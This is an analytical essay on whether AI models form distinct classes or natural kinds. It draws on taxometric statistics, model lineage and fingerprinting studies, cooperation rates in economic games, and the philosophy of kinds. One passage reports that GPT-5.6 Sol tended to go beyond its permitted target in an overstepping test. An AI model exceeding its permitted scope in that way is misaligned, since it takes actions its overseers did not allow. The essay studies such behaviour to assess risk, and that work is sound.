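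However, enough classes can imitate any continuum. If three classes pass 20%, 50% and 80% of every test, they may just be steps on a scale of general capability. Classes whose profiles cross are more interesting, such as one that is better at coding and another that is better at images. Mixture models allow both separate classes and continuous variation within each class. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes using them on benchmark data to look for distinct subpopulations of language models.

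### Meehl's question about diagnoses

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a psychiatric diagnosis marks a category or the far end of a continuum. The American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl devised taxometric analysis to settle such disputes. He believed that people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a real category, which he called a taxon, and he wanted a method that could prove him wrong.

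One of the procedures, MAXCOV, uses three measurements at a time. A researcher could sort AI models by their image scores, divide them into slices, and compute the covariance of coding and mathematics scores in each slice. Covariance is the average product of two scores' differences from their means, so it is large when the two rise and fall together. Suppose the models form two groups, one averaging 40 points higher than the other in both subjects, and coding and mathematics scores are unrelated within each group. The covariance in a slice is then $p(1-p) \times 40 \times 40$, where $p$ is the share of models in the slice that come from the stronger group.

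| Slice by image score | Share from the stronger group | Covariance with two groups | Covariance on a continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0% | 0 | 150 |
| Low | 10% | 144 | 150 |
| Middle | 50% | 400 | 150 |
| High | 90% | 144 | 150 |
| Highest | 100% | 0 | 150 |

If there are two groups, the covariance peaks in the slices where they mix, whereas on a simple continuum it is the same in every slice. The peak can appear even if a plot of each score shows only one hump. (The value of 150 is invented.)

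Taxometric studies usually run several such procedures and check whether they agree. Early researchers judged the curves by eye. In 2007, Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron introduced a numerical index, the comparison curve fit index (CCFI). The analyst simulates one dataset with two categories and another with a continuum, both matched to the real data in other respects, and measures how far the real curve is from each:

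$$\text{CCFI} = \frac{\text{distance from the continuum curve}}{\text{distance from the continuum curve} + \text{distance from the category curve}}.$$

If the real curve averages 6 units from the continuum curve and 2 from the category curve, the index is 0.75. Values above 0.55 support categories, values below 0.45 support a continuum, and values in between are ambiguous.

### What forty years of taxometrics found

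Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. About 76% favored a continuum, 17% favored a category and the rest were ambiguous. Of another 185 findings that did not use the index, 58% favored a category. Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2012) had earlier reviewed 311 findings with more than 500,000 participants. The original researchers had reported categories in 38.9% of those findings, but the reviewers estimated the true rate at 14.0% after allowing for weaknesses in the methods.

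Findings that used the index gave little support to Meehl's own hypothesis that schizotypy, the traits he linked to schizophrenia, is a category. Only one of those 11 findings supported a category, compared with 29 of the 33 findings made without the index. The method does find some categories, including biological sex and, on weaker evidence, autism and problem gambling.

The case for autism as a category shows how the choice of participants can make a continuous trait look categorical. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated a continuous trait and gave a diagnosis to everyone in the top 1%. They drew 1,000 people from the general population, added 1,000 with a diagnosis, and ran the usual analysis on the merged sample. The median index over 1,000 repetitions was 0.88, and it never fell below 0.80, although the simulated population contained no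 categories. When all 2,000 people came from the general population, the median was 0.47. Mixture modelling produced the same error, with two groups selected in the merged data and one in the unmerged data.

In the published studies Toffalini and colleagues reviewed, 20 of 31 analyses with known or suspected merging of samples supported a category, compared with 8 of 54 where merging was unlikely. Haslam and colleagues found no significant effect of merged samples across psychology as a whole, so the harm probably depends on how researchers merge them. Comparisons of AI models are clearly at risk, because a researcher could naturally combine a dozen flagship models from the news with a hundred small ones that anyone can download. Few models would then fall in the middle of the range because of how the researcher chose them.

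Psychology's record is a reason to doubt classes identified by clustering alone. It is weaker evidence of how often AI models form classes, because human traits mostly reflect many small influences, while developers make some all-or-nothing choices, such as whether a model can take images as input.

### Why models are harder to test than people

The median sample size for taxometric findings was about 965 people. Haznitrama and colleagues, who wanted benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models, had 156 models. A class of frontier models might have only a dozen members, and detecting a small category depends more on how many members it has than on their share of the sample. Toffalini and colleagues see a risk that studies of language impairment with fewer than 60 affected children missed a real category. Failing to find a class of a dozen models would therefore be weak evidence that no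 such class exists.

Many models are also close relatives. Developers and hobbyists make hundreds of versions of one base model, and these tend to share its strengths and weaknesses. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and two members of one family correlate at $\rho$, the sample holds roughly as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For 200 models in ten families of 20 with a correlation of 0.8, that is about 12. With only five models from each family, it is still about 12, so leaving out the other 150 costs almost nothing. Leaving them out also prevents a popular base model from producing a hump of its own. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) sets such a limit, of five models per family and owner.

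Linguists face the same problem with languages such as Spanish and Italian, which share features because both descend from Latin. *Computational Typology* (2025) deals with it by estimating variation between language families separately from variation within them. The same method could work for AI models if their ancestry were public, but developers often keep it secret. It may be possible to reconstruct some of that ancestry. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrowed methods from genetics and recovered the known family tree of five Mistral models exactly.

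Developers' training choices can also make scores look grouped. Many developers train towards well-known benchmarks, which can push many models close to the maximum score and create a hump there. If only some developers train for a skill, a gap opens between their models and the rest, but it may close once others train for it too. Kearns doubts that the usual statistics of factor models apply to language models as they do to people, and notes that selective reporting can distort benchmark results.

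Groups found in propensity scores could also simply be models that share answering habits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave tests of personality and risk preference to 56 models and found that response bias affected the answers more than any trait did. For example, a model that agrees with almost every statement will look sociable on one questionnaire and anxious on another.

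Finally, the population of models changes within months. An analysis of a single season's models has very few to work with, while an analysis that pools several years mixes old, weak models with new, strong ones. If developers release new generations in bursts, gaps between release dates can then look like gaps between classes.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested whether AI models form discrete classes by running a taxometric analysis on their profiles or by comparing latent classes with a latent trait. Some studies do group models, but grouping them does not test whether the groups are real. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), for example, groups based on grading style largely followed developer and generation.

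Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that different models' metaphors about time fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the analysis with several clustering methods, and every method produced more than two clusters. When a language model labeled 750 new responses by the image they used, one image dominated, followed by a long tail of rarer ones. These results contradict the claim of two clusters, but they concern ideas in texts and do not show whether the models themselves form groups.

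A proper test of model profiles would need results on individual questions, from one harness at one effort setting, for several hundred models. Researchers should choose the models by a single rule, such as including every model released in the past year with more than a certain number of users, rather than recruit strong and weak models separately. They should also record each model's ancestry and release date. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that profiles on this scale are possible, but it describes models by the probabilities they assign to texts, and developers of closed models often don't reveal those probabilities.

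The analysts would then choose the scores in advance, keep at most five models per family, and place capability scores on a common scale instead of using raw percentages. They would simulate one population with classes and another with a continuum, both with the same family tree as the real models, because a simulation that treats every model as independent could lead them to mistake a large family for a class. They would run the test on the simulated data first to learn how large a gap it could detect. With the equivalent of only a dozen independent models, the test might detect only the widest gaps.

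If classes did appear, they should appear again when analysts leave out any one developer's models, and when they test models released later. Toffalini and colleagues also argue that a psychiatric subtype should not be accepted unless it predicts outcomes better than severity alone. For AI models, knowing a model's class would have to improve predictions of skills and behaviors not used to form the classes, beyond what its position on the continuous scales predicts.

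## Do models of one family share a profile?

Model families, such as Claude and Gemini, are the obvious candidates for classes of AI models, if such classes exist. Researchers can recognize a model, and usually its family, from a few words of its output. But when 25 models played games that test cooperation, models from the same family often differed about as much as models from different families. Knowing a model's family is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

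### What relatives share

A developer first trains a base model to predict a large body of text, then trains it further to act as an assistant, using example answers and ratings of its replies. Some developers also write rules of conduct and train their models to follow them, as Anthropic does with what it calls a constitution. Two models built with the same base model, training data or rules should therefore have some abilities and behaviors in common.

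Fine-tuning creates the closest relationship, because the new model starts with an exact copy of a finished model's parameters and keeps whatever the further training doesn't change, including flaws. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that an attack prompt developed against a base model works better on models fine-tuned from it than one developed against an unrelated model does.

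Two models from one developer may have no such tie, because the developer can train each generation from scratch on new data. Outsiders often can't tell whether it did, so researchers usually sort models by developer or brand name, which is only a rough guide to descent.

Models from different developers can also be related. Some developers train their models on the output of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Most use the same public web pages, which now contain a good deal of model-written text. Hobbyists also merge two or more models by combining their parameters, so the resulting model has no single parent.

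Models from different developers are very similar in some respects. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree," up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh also followed three open training pipelines stage by stage and found that models moved most toward the common answers when developers trained them on example answers. The similarity may arise because developers use similar examples, or examples that other models wrote, but the census does not establish the cause.

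Models can give the same answer without sharing an error, as when both name an oak as a tree. Shared errors would matter more, because a model that makes the same mistakes as another is of little use for checking its work. Measuring shared errors requires questions with wrong answers. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, and each picks a wrong option independently and at random, they pick the same one a third of the time. Agreement above that level suggests a common cause, though the cause could be a misleading question instead of shared training. The census has no such wrong options, so it can't be used to measure how often models from different developers make the same errors.

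### Rebuilding a family tree

Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them. Models descended from it keep much of this increase, and Ogawa and colleagues use this to work out which model descends from which. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make model A, then fine-tunes A on law to make model B. B assigns a higher probability than the base model to both the mathematics and the law examples, but a higher probability than A only to the law examples. A rise on exactly one task therefore suggests a parent, and a rise on two suggests a more distant ancestor. The comparison also shows the direction of descent, because A assigns the law examples a lower probability than B does.

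The method scores every ordered pair of models in this way and chooses the tree with the highest total score. The team built 25 trees from three base models and seven tasks. When the test used the fine-tuning examples themselves, the method found the right parent for 74% of the models, while guessing would find about 17% in a tree of seven models. The conditions were favorable, because the team knew the base model and the full list of tasks, and no model was missing from the trees.

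A coarser reconstruction is possible with less information. PhyloLM needs only a model's output, but its tree doesn't distinguish parents from children. *LLM DNA* (2025) reports a tree based on distances between models' behavior. The method did not use release dates, but the tree broadly matched the real order of development, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Successive versions of Qwen and Gemma were further apart than those of Llama, so how much models of the same family resemble each other can vary considerably.

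### Recognizing a model by its words

Identification works even on questions where most models agree, because it relies on the exceptions. In *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), each of 94 models has a profile that records how often it gave each answer to each question. To identify an unknown model, the method collects new answers and in effect ranks the candidates by a product with one factor for each answer $i$:

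$$\prod_i \frac{k_i + 0.1}{t_i + 0.1\,v_i}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of times the candidate gave the same answer to the same question, $t_i$ is the number of answers in its profile for that question, and $v_i$ is essentially the number of different answers that all the models gave. The candidate with the highest product wins. (Parikh adds up logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking.)

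Suppose two models each have eight recorded answers to "Name a smell," and $v_i$ is 20. One always said "petrichor," the smell of rain on dry ground, and the other always said "lavender." If the unknown model says "petrichor," the fraction is 8.1/10 = 0.81 for the first candidate and 0.1/10 = 0.01 for the second, so this answer favors the first by a factor of 81. If both candidates always say "oak" when asked to name a tree, that question doesn't help distinguish them. A few unusual answers that a model gives consistently are enough to identify it, even if its other answers match those of other models.

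Other studies used different kinds of output. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reports identification from a sequence of whole numbers. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models openings with no topic, such as "Actually," and let them continue.

| Study | Models | Evidence for each guess | Right family | Right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
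| Parikh | 94 | 40 one-word answers | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| *One Sequence Is Enough* | 51 | One number sequence | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Kwon and Zou | 16 | One free text | 80.4% | 49.6% |

The two figures in the last row have different baselines, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that families are much easier to recognize than individual models. Seven of the 16 models belong to the Qwen family, so always guessing Qwen would give the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing an individual model at random.

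These figures also don't directly measure how much models in the same family resemble one another, because the unknown model's own profile is among the candidates, and a guess that names the right model also names the right family. The wrong guesses are more informative. With one number sequence, 55 of 756 guesses named the wrong model, and 37 of those named another model from the right family. If the families were equal in size and the errors were random, only about two of the 55 would have done so.

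*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing 165 models on one-word answers in four languages. The nearest other model belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. But the families didn't form separate clusters. When Bruckner divided the models into as many clusters as there were families, the clusters barely matched the families, scoring 0.023 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

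A close match does not prove descent either. On Parikh's questions, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's nearest neighbors. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model for it. One model may descend from the other, but training one on the other's output could also produce a close match.

### Why a signature is not a class

Any stable difference, however trivial, can give a model a recognizable signature. If a signature were enough to define a class, nearly every one of Parikh's 94 models would be its own class. A useful class of capability or safety has to support predictions about other things, and how often a model uses the word "petrichor" doesn't help predict whether it can break into a server.

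Kwon and Zou conclude that the topics a model tends to write about are not a reliable guide to its competence. In their experiment, more than half of the texts from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, were about programming or mathematics. Llama wrote literature most often, and Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, yet it does not necessarily score lower than other models on legal benchmarks. Claudiness, the pattern of strengths that Claude models share, does concern competence, but it barely exceeded what random numbers produce.

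### Twenty-five models at play

Games give a better test of whether families share tendencies that matter, because they show what models do as well as how they write. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games from economics, making 826,990 decisions. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this at the start. Neutral letters stood for the options, so the word "cooperate" couldn't influence a model's choice.

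The models differed little in games where both players gain by making matching choices. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient for strategic depth, which measures how far a player reasons ahead about others, was 0.11. Cooperation rates varied much more across ten games that set private gain against the common good, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. By comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

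Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the main predictor of its cooperation. The rates for the three developers with the most models only partly support that claim.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, in order of release |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku (small) | 39.8% (4.5) |
| Claude Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5), 70.9% (4.6) |
| Claude Opus | 70.4% (4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |
| GPT Nano (smallest) | 15.1% (4.1), 1.5% (5) |
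| GPT Mini (small) | 50.3% (4o), 38.5% (4.1), 6.3% (5) |
| GPT (large) | 53.7% (4.1), 23.0% (5.3), 48.4% (5.4) |
| Gemini Flash (small) | 8.3% (2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
| Gemini Pro (large) | 56.2% (3), 35.7% (3.1) |

(The table leaves out two versions that reason at length before answering. Their rates were within two points of the standard versions.)

The four larger Claude models are within 2.5 points of one another, but Haiku is about 30 points below them. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, while Google's Flash models cooperated more. Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Between the Mini versions, the decline is eightfold. The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

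Differences between developers account for about 40% of the variance across all 25 published rates, but random labels would account for 25% on average. That baseline is high partly because three of the developers have only one model each, and a single model always matches its own group's average. Splitting the models into nine frontier models and 16 others, most of them small, accounts for 36% of the variance, compared with 4% for random labels. These figures don't support the claim that developer matters more than size. Among the three developers in the table, developer accounts for 36% of the variance, compared with about 11% by chance, so it probably does have some influence.

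### Unlike models, unlike opponents

The comparison between small and large models is also flawed because the two groups faced different opponents. The 16 mostly small models played one another, copies of themselves and simple programs with fixed strategies, with five trials for each pairing and game. The nine frontier models played only the programs, with one trial each. A model that repays cooperation with cooperation will look less cooperative when it plays against more defectors.

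Affonso's data allow a rough estimate of how much this matters for the gap between Claude models. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. For Haiku 4.5 the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50%. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, its rate after the first round would have been

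$$0.72 \times 68.5\% + 0.28 \times 5.1\% \approx 51\%,$$

instead of about 37%. The gap between them would shrink from about 32 points to 17. This probably corrects too much, because some of the programs copy the other player's last move, so Opus earned part of the cooperation it met. Haiku does seem less cooperative than Opus, but 30 points is not a trustworthy measure of the difference.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the most similar pair, although Sonnet cooperated far more in the games. The two Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite, were clearly different from each other. Models that are similar on one set of scores may therefore differ on another, and questionnaire answers may mostly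 reflect answering habits, as Meyer and colleagues found.

### Clusters of wording, types of player

Affonso also tested whether each developer's models form a cluster, using the silhouette score, which is high when models are closer to their own group than to others. The average across all developers was 0.001, so models do not generally cluster by developer. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60, which means OpenAI's models were typically closer to other developers' models than to one another. With Anthropic's models excluded, models from the same developer were no closer together than models from different developers.

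These scores are based on the words in the models' written reasoning, not their moves. Claude models used "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as other models. This is evidence that they share a way of explaining decisions, and it fits with Haiku sounding like Opus while cooperating less. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's constitution may explain the consistency, but acknowledges that the data can't show the cause.

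The study also sorts models into types of player. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates after more than 60% of its opponent's cooperative moves and after fewer than 10% of its opponent's defections. A "grudge-holder" also passes the 60% threshold but cooperates after fewer than 3% of defections. Gemini 3 Pro, at 2.8%, is a grudge-holder, while the version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reasons at length, at 3.7%, is a strict reciprocator. The study labels GPT-4.1 a strict reciprocator too, although its rate of 1.5% meets the definition of a grudge-holder. These types are cut-offs on a continuum, and the Gemini and Claude models get different labels even though their rates differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

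The models differ more sharply in the last round, when a player who knows the game is ending can defect without fear of punishment. Gemini 3 Pro went from 54% cooperation in round nine to zero in round ten, while Opus 4.6 stayed at about 57%. This looks more like a difference in structure, but it doesn't match the model families. GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5%, like Gemini, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell between the two patterns, dropping from 61% to 32%. Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not reason backward from the end of the game, an explanation Affonso could not rule out.

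### From a tested model to its successor

In the table of cooperation rates, a model's rate was typically no better a guide to the next version's rate than the rate of a model picked at random. The table contains ten steps from one tested release to the next in the same product line, with a median change of about 20 points up or down. The median difference between any two of the 25 models picked at random is also about 20 points. The two Claude steps were exceptions, with changes of less than two points. Both were small version updates, but the equally small updates from GPT-5.3 to 5.4 and from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro brought changes of 25 and 21 points.

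Safety can also improve or worsen between models of one family. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models for 94 kinds of risk. In the basic safety tests, attacks succeeded much less often against Gemini 3 Flash than against Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimized for long reasoning, was more vulnerable than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 on several measures. Tong and colleagues see the DeepSeek result as support for a trade-off between reasoning and safety, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a general one, especially when the newer Gemini model was safer. The paper also credits some of Gemini's progress to better filtering, so part of the gain may come from its safeguards rather than the model itself.

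The change was especially large in OpenAI's own test of overstepping, where GPT-6 Astra showed none of GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to go beyond its permitted target. Assuming that Astra had inherited that tendency would have greatly overstated its risk, and the same assumption could understate the risk of a later model.

Predicting a new model's behavior from its family's trend is also risky. Parikh measured how unusual each model's one-word answers were, in bits, where each additional bit means the answers are half as likely among all the other models' answers. Claude models became more conventional over several generations, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest value of any model. Some later releases reversed the trend, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. One-word answers are harmless, but nothing suggests that trends in more important tendencies are safer to extend.

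How well a test result carries over to a related model depends on what the test measured. A successor is likely to match its predecessor's general level of capability, since developers usually release new models to improve on old ones. A weakness in a parent model is a good reason to look for the same weakness in a model fine-tuned from it. But a good safety result carries over much less reliably, because further training can change a model's tendencies while leaving most of its capabilities intact. Wang and colleagues found that developers differ in safety even at similar levels of capability. This may help an official decide which models to test first, but it isn't enough to predict how a particular new model will behave.

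Results carry over most safely when the model has not changed at all, and signatures can help check this. Parikh checked 96 services that offered open models, and 92 gave answers that matched the model they advertised. One service advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but ran Google's Gemma 4, so a buyer who relied on safety tests of Maverick would have had results for the wrong model. A service can also match the advertised model and still behave differently. With enough questions, the method identified more than 90% of models even after Parikh added a system prompt, which can considerably change a model's propensities.

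## Could a group of models be a natural kind?

Scores have not shown that AI models form separate classes, and a family name is a poor guide to how the next model in that family will behave. But scores measure only effects, so models could still belong to natural kinds, the groupings that reflect the structure of the world, if shared causes make them alike.

Three groupings of models are candidates for natural kinds. The first is a developer's family, such as Claude, which groups models by origin. The second is "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The third is a capability level, such as "expert-level in biology", which includes every model that does as well as specialists on some set of biology tests. Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, and how well each grouping qualifies depends on the theory.

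### Kinds with essences

According to essentialists, every natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. The essence of gold is having 79 protons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists six criteria that philosophers have suggested for natural kinds, and two are especially hard for groups of AI models to meet. There must be no smooth transition between kinds, as there is none between the chemical elements. And if two kinds overlap, one must contain the other, as mammals include cats.

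Grouping models by developer gives clear boundaries, because a company either released a model or didn't. But "released by Google" is a category like "cars manufactured in Germany," which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as neither arbitrary nor natural, since it reflects human interests. Shared ancestry looks more natural, but it comes in degrees, because a developer can train a new model on answers from two rivals' models in any proportion. A model made by merging two others also belongs to both of their lines, although neither line contains the other.

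Reasoning models are not sharply separated from other models either, because users can often choose how much a model reasons. A capability level is defined by a cut-off on a score, and models can score anywhere above or below it.

None of the three groupings has an essence in this strict sense. That doesn't rule them out as natural kinds, because biological species have trouble meeting the same criteria, and most people still think tigers are more than a convenient category. It also matters little that models are man-made. Vitamin C from a factory is the same substance as vitamin C from an orange, though philosophers are less sure that substances that exist only because people make them are natural kinds.

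### Kinds as a basis for prediction

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) connected kinds with the problem of predicting new cases from old ones. He discussed Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue." A thing is grue if somebody examines it before midnight tonight and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect an emerald first examined tomorrow to be green, not blue.

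Quine answers that green things are a kind and grue things are not, because green emeralds resemble one another more than a green emerald resembles a blue one. We can extend a property from observed cases to new ones when it picks out a kind. Quine admits that this relies on a notion of similarity whose scientific standing is dubious. But standards of similarity can improve, and in a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how people start with an inborn sense of what looks alike and later adopt standards based on scientific theory.

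On this view, a model's family name can support some predictions about it and not others. Claude models explain their decisions in similar words, so the explanations of a few are a fair guide to how another will word its own. Cooperation is harder to predict this way, since the small Claude Haiku cooperated much less than the larger Claude models in Affonso's games.

The most obvious similarity among reasoning models is that they write out long working before they answer. A theory of how they learn might group them differently. One developer may have rewarded its model for reaching correct answers, while another trained its model to imitate a rival's written reasoning. The two models' working would look alike, but they might fail on different problems.

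Knowing that a model is "expert-level in biology" does help us predict its other results, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Knowing its actual score helps more. Similarly, knowing that someone is taller than 180 centimeters helps us guess their weight, but knowing their exact height helps more, and average weight doesn't jump at 180 centimeters.

### Clusters that a mechanism holds together

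Richard Boyd, another American philosopher, proposed that kinds such as species are homeostatic property clusters, a theory that fits them better than essentialism does. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives three conditions for such a cluster: certain properties tend to occur together, causal mechanisms keep them together, and the kind's boundaries may be fuzzy. Tigers share stripes, teeth and hunting habits because they interbreed, have common ancestors and live in similar ways. A three-legged white tiger is still a tiger, and tigers are still a species even though hybrids exist.

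Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, extends this treatment to social kinds that matter for explanation or prediction, so the theory can include things that people make. We can also use it to decide what to look for in AI models.

| Grouping | What might hold the properties together | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's family | Copied parameters, shared data and training methods, common rules of conduct | Training from scratch on new data, learning from a rival's output, new safety training |
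| Reasoning models | Rewards for correct answers, time to reason before each answer | A low effort setting, imitation of another model's reasoning |
| Expert-level in biology | Broad training that raises many skills, knowledge that serves many tasks | Leaving topics out of the training data, training for one test, reliance on a search tool |

Copying is the strongest mechanism in the table, so models fine-tuned from one base are the closest thing in AI to a species. A brand name is a weaker basis for grouping models, because the developer can rebuild everything between releases. Developers hold some properties steady by testing versions of a model before release and rejecting those that break their rules. This works a little like natural selection, but it preserves only the properties the developer tests for and wants to keep, and GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of overstepping was evidently not one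 of them.

Training a model to reason could improve its mathematics, coding and planning together, which would make reasoning models a modest cluster. The cluster doesn't seem to extend to social behavior. In Affonso's games, the extended-reasoning versions of two models cooperated almost exactly as often as the standard versions. Another difficulty is that "reasoning" partly describes how someone has set the model up, since the same parameters can give a quick answer or a long deliberation depending on the effort setting.

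A mechanism, broad training, probably also links skill in biology to other skills. Ren and colleagues found that models with greater general capability almost always knew more about biological weapons. But broad training has this effect at every level of capability, so it doesn't explain why models above a particular score would form a group. That would require something new to appear near the cut-off, such as a way of planning experiments that weaker models lack altogether.

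Models at the same capability level may also have reached it in different ways. Jade, long thought to be one mineral, turned out to be two. Similarly, one model might get expert scores from knowledge stored in its parameters and another from searching the scientific literature. Without internet access, only the second model's scores would fall.

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, disagrees with Boyd's emphasis on mechanisms, arguing that a causal mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient and that what matters is whether the cluster is stable. This makes the test easier to apply, because outsiders can check whether properties stay together without knowing how a company trained its models. The test is still hard for brand families to pass, since properties such as cooperation have often changed sharply from one release to the next.

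### Several classifications at once

John Dupré, a British philosopher of science, argues that there is more than one correct way to sort things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "promiscuous realism" holds that the world contains countless real similarities, and that our interests determine which of them we use. For example, florists count the calla lily as a lily and botanists don't, and both can be right. Dupré accepts that kinds can overlap without one containing the other, and that the boundary between two kinds can be gradual.

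On this view, a model can belong at once to the Claude family, the reasoning models and the models with expert knowledge of biology. An engineer who finds a flaw should look at which models are related by descent, since they may have inherited it. A customer comparing prices may care more about whether a model is a reasoning model, because long reasoning takes more computing. A biosecurity official needs to know what the model can do, whoever made it.

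Promiscuous realism fits how people use the labels, but it is also the easiest theory to satisfy. Models whose names begin with G also share a property. Dupré can reject that grouping because a shared initial doesn't help predict anything else about a model, but that is the reason Quine would give. "Expert-level in biology" is harder to reject because it supports many predictions, though these come from the underlying scores. The theory may allow it as one legitimate grouping among many, but that is no reason to think a boundary exists where somebody drew the line.

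### Labels that change what they describe

People can change when an expert classifies them, unlike gold. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect, and his *Kinds of People* (2006) illustrates it with multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists came to expect many personalities, and therapists encouraged patients to produce more.

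Hacking stresses that the name alone doesn't create this loop, which also involves the people classified, the experts and their institutions, and the beliefs that circulate among them. For AI models, the equivalents would include benchmark makers, evaluators, customers and above all developers. If customers prefer models that count as "expert-level in biology," developers will train for the tests that determine which models qualify. If the label brings burdensome duties, some developers may try to keep their models just below the threshold.

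Such training can weaken the connection that made the label useful. Suppose models that pass a biology exam can usually plan a real experiment too, because both require a broad understanding of the subject. If developers then drill their models on exam questions, more models will pass without getting better at planning experiments. The looping effect can also strengthen a grouping. If every developer copies the methods behind the first successful reasoning models, later reasoning models will have more in common with each other.

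The patients Hacking described came to see themselves as having multiple personalities, but a loop through developers doesn't require models to have any view of themselves. A second, more speculative loop could run through training data, since the web contains many descriptions of how particular models behave, and later models may learn to match them.

Hacking eventually rejected the idea of a distinct class of natural kinds, though he still thought some classifications were more natural than others. In *Natural Kinds* (2007), he described the philosophical tradition as being in disarray, with too many incompatible theories. If he is right, whether Claude counts as a natural kind matters less than which properties we can infer from knowing that a model is Claude.

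### General intelligence as a cluster

Reynolds uses Boyd's theory to criticize a scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. The scheme tests ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, and gives each a weight of 10%. A model that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing new long-term memories still gets nine points from those two areas. Reynolds objects that such a model can't build on experience, while a slow model with a good memory can.

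The deeper argument is that a list of abilities doesn't add up to intelligence unless something keeps them together. A person whose working memory suffers under stress can compensate by relying on what they already know. Reynolds therefore proposes to disturb a model, for instance by rewording questions or removing its tools, and to measure three things from 0 to 1. They are how well the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives ($p$), how much taught material the model retains across sessions ($d$), and how far its errors fall over repeated attempts ($e$). The combined stability index is

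$$\text{CSI} = (p \times d \times e)^{1/3}.$$

A model with 0.9 for $p$ and $e$ but only 0.2 for $d$ scores about 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. The formula penalizes a serious weakness because Reynolds thinks strength elsewhere can't fully make up for it.

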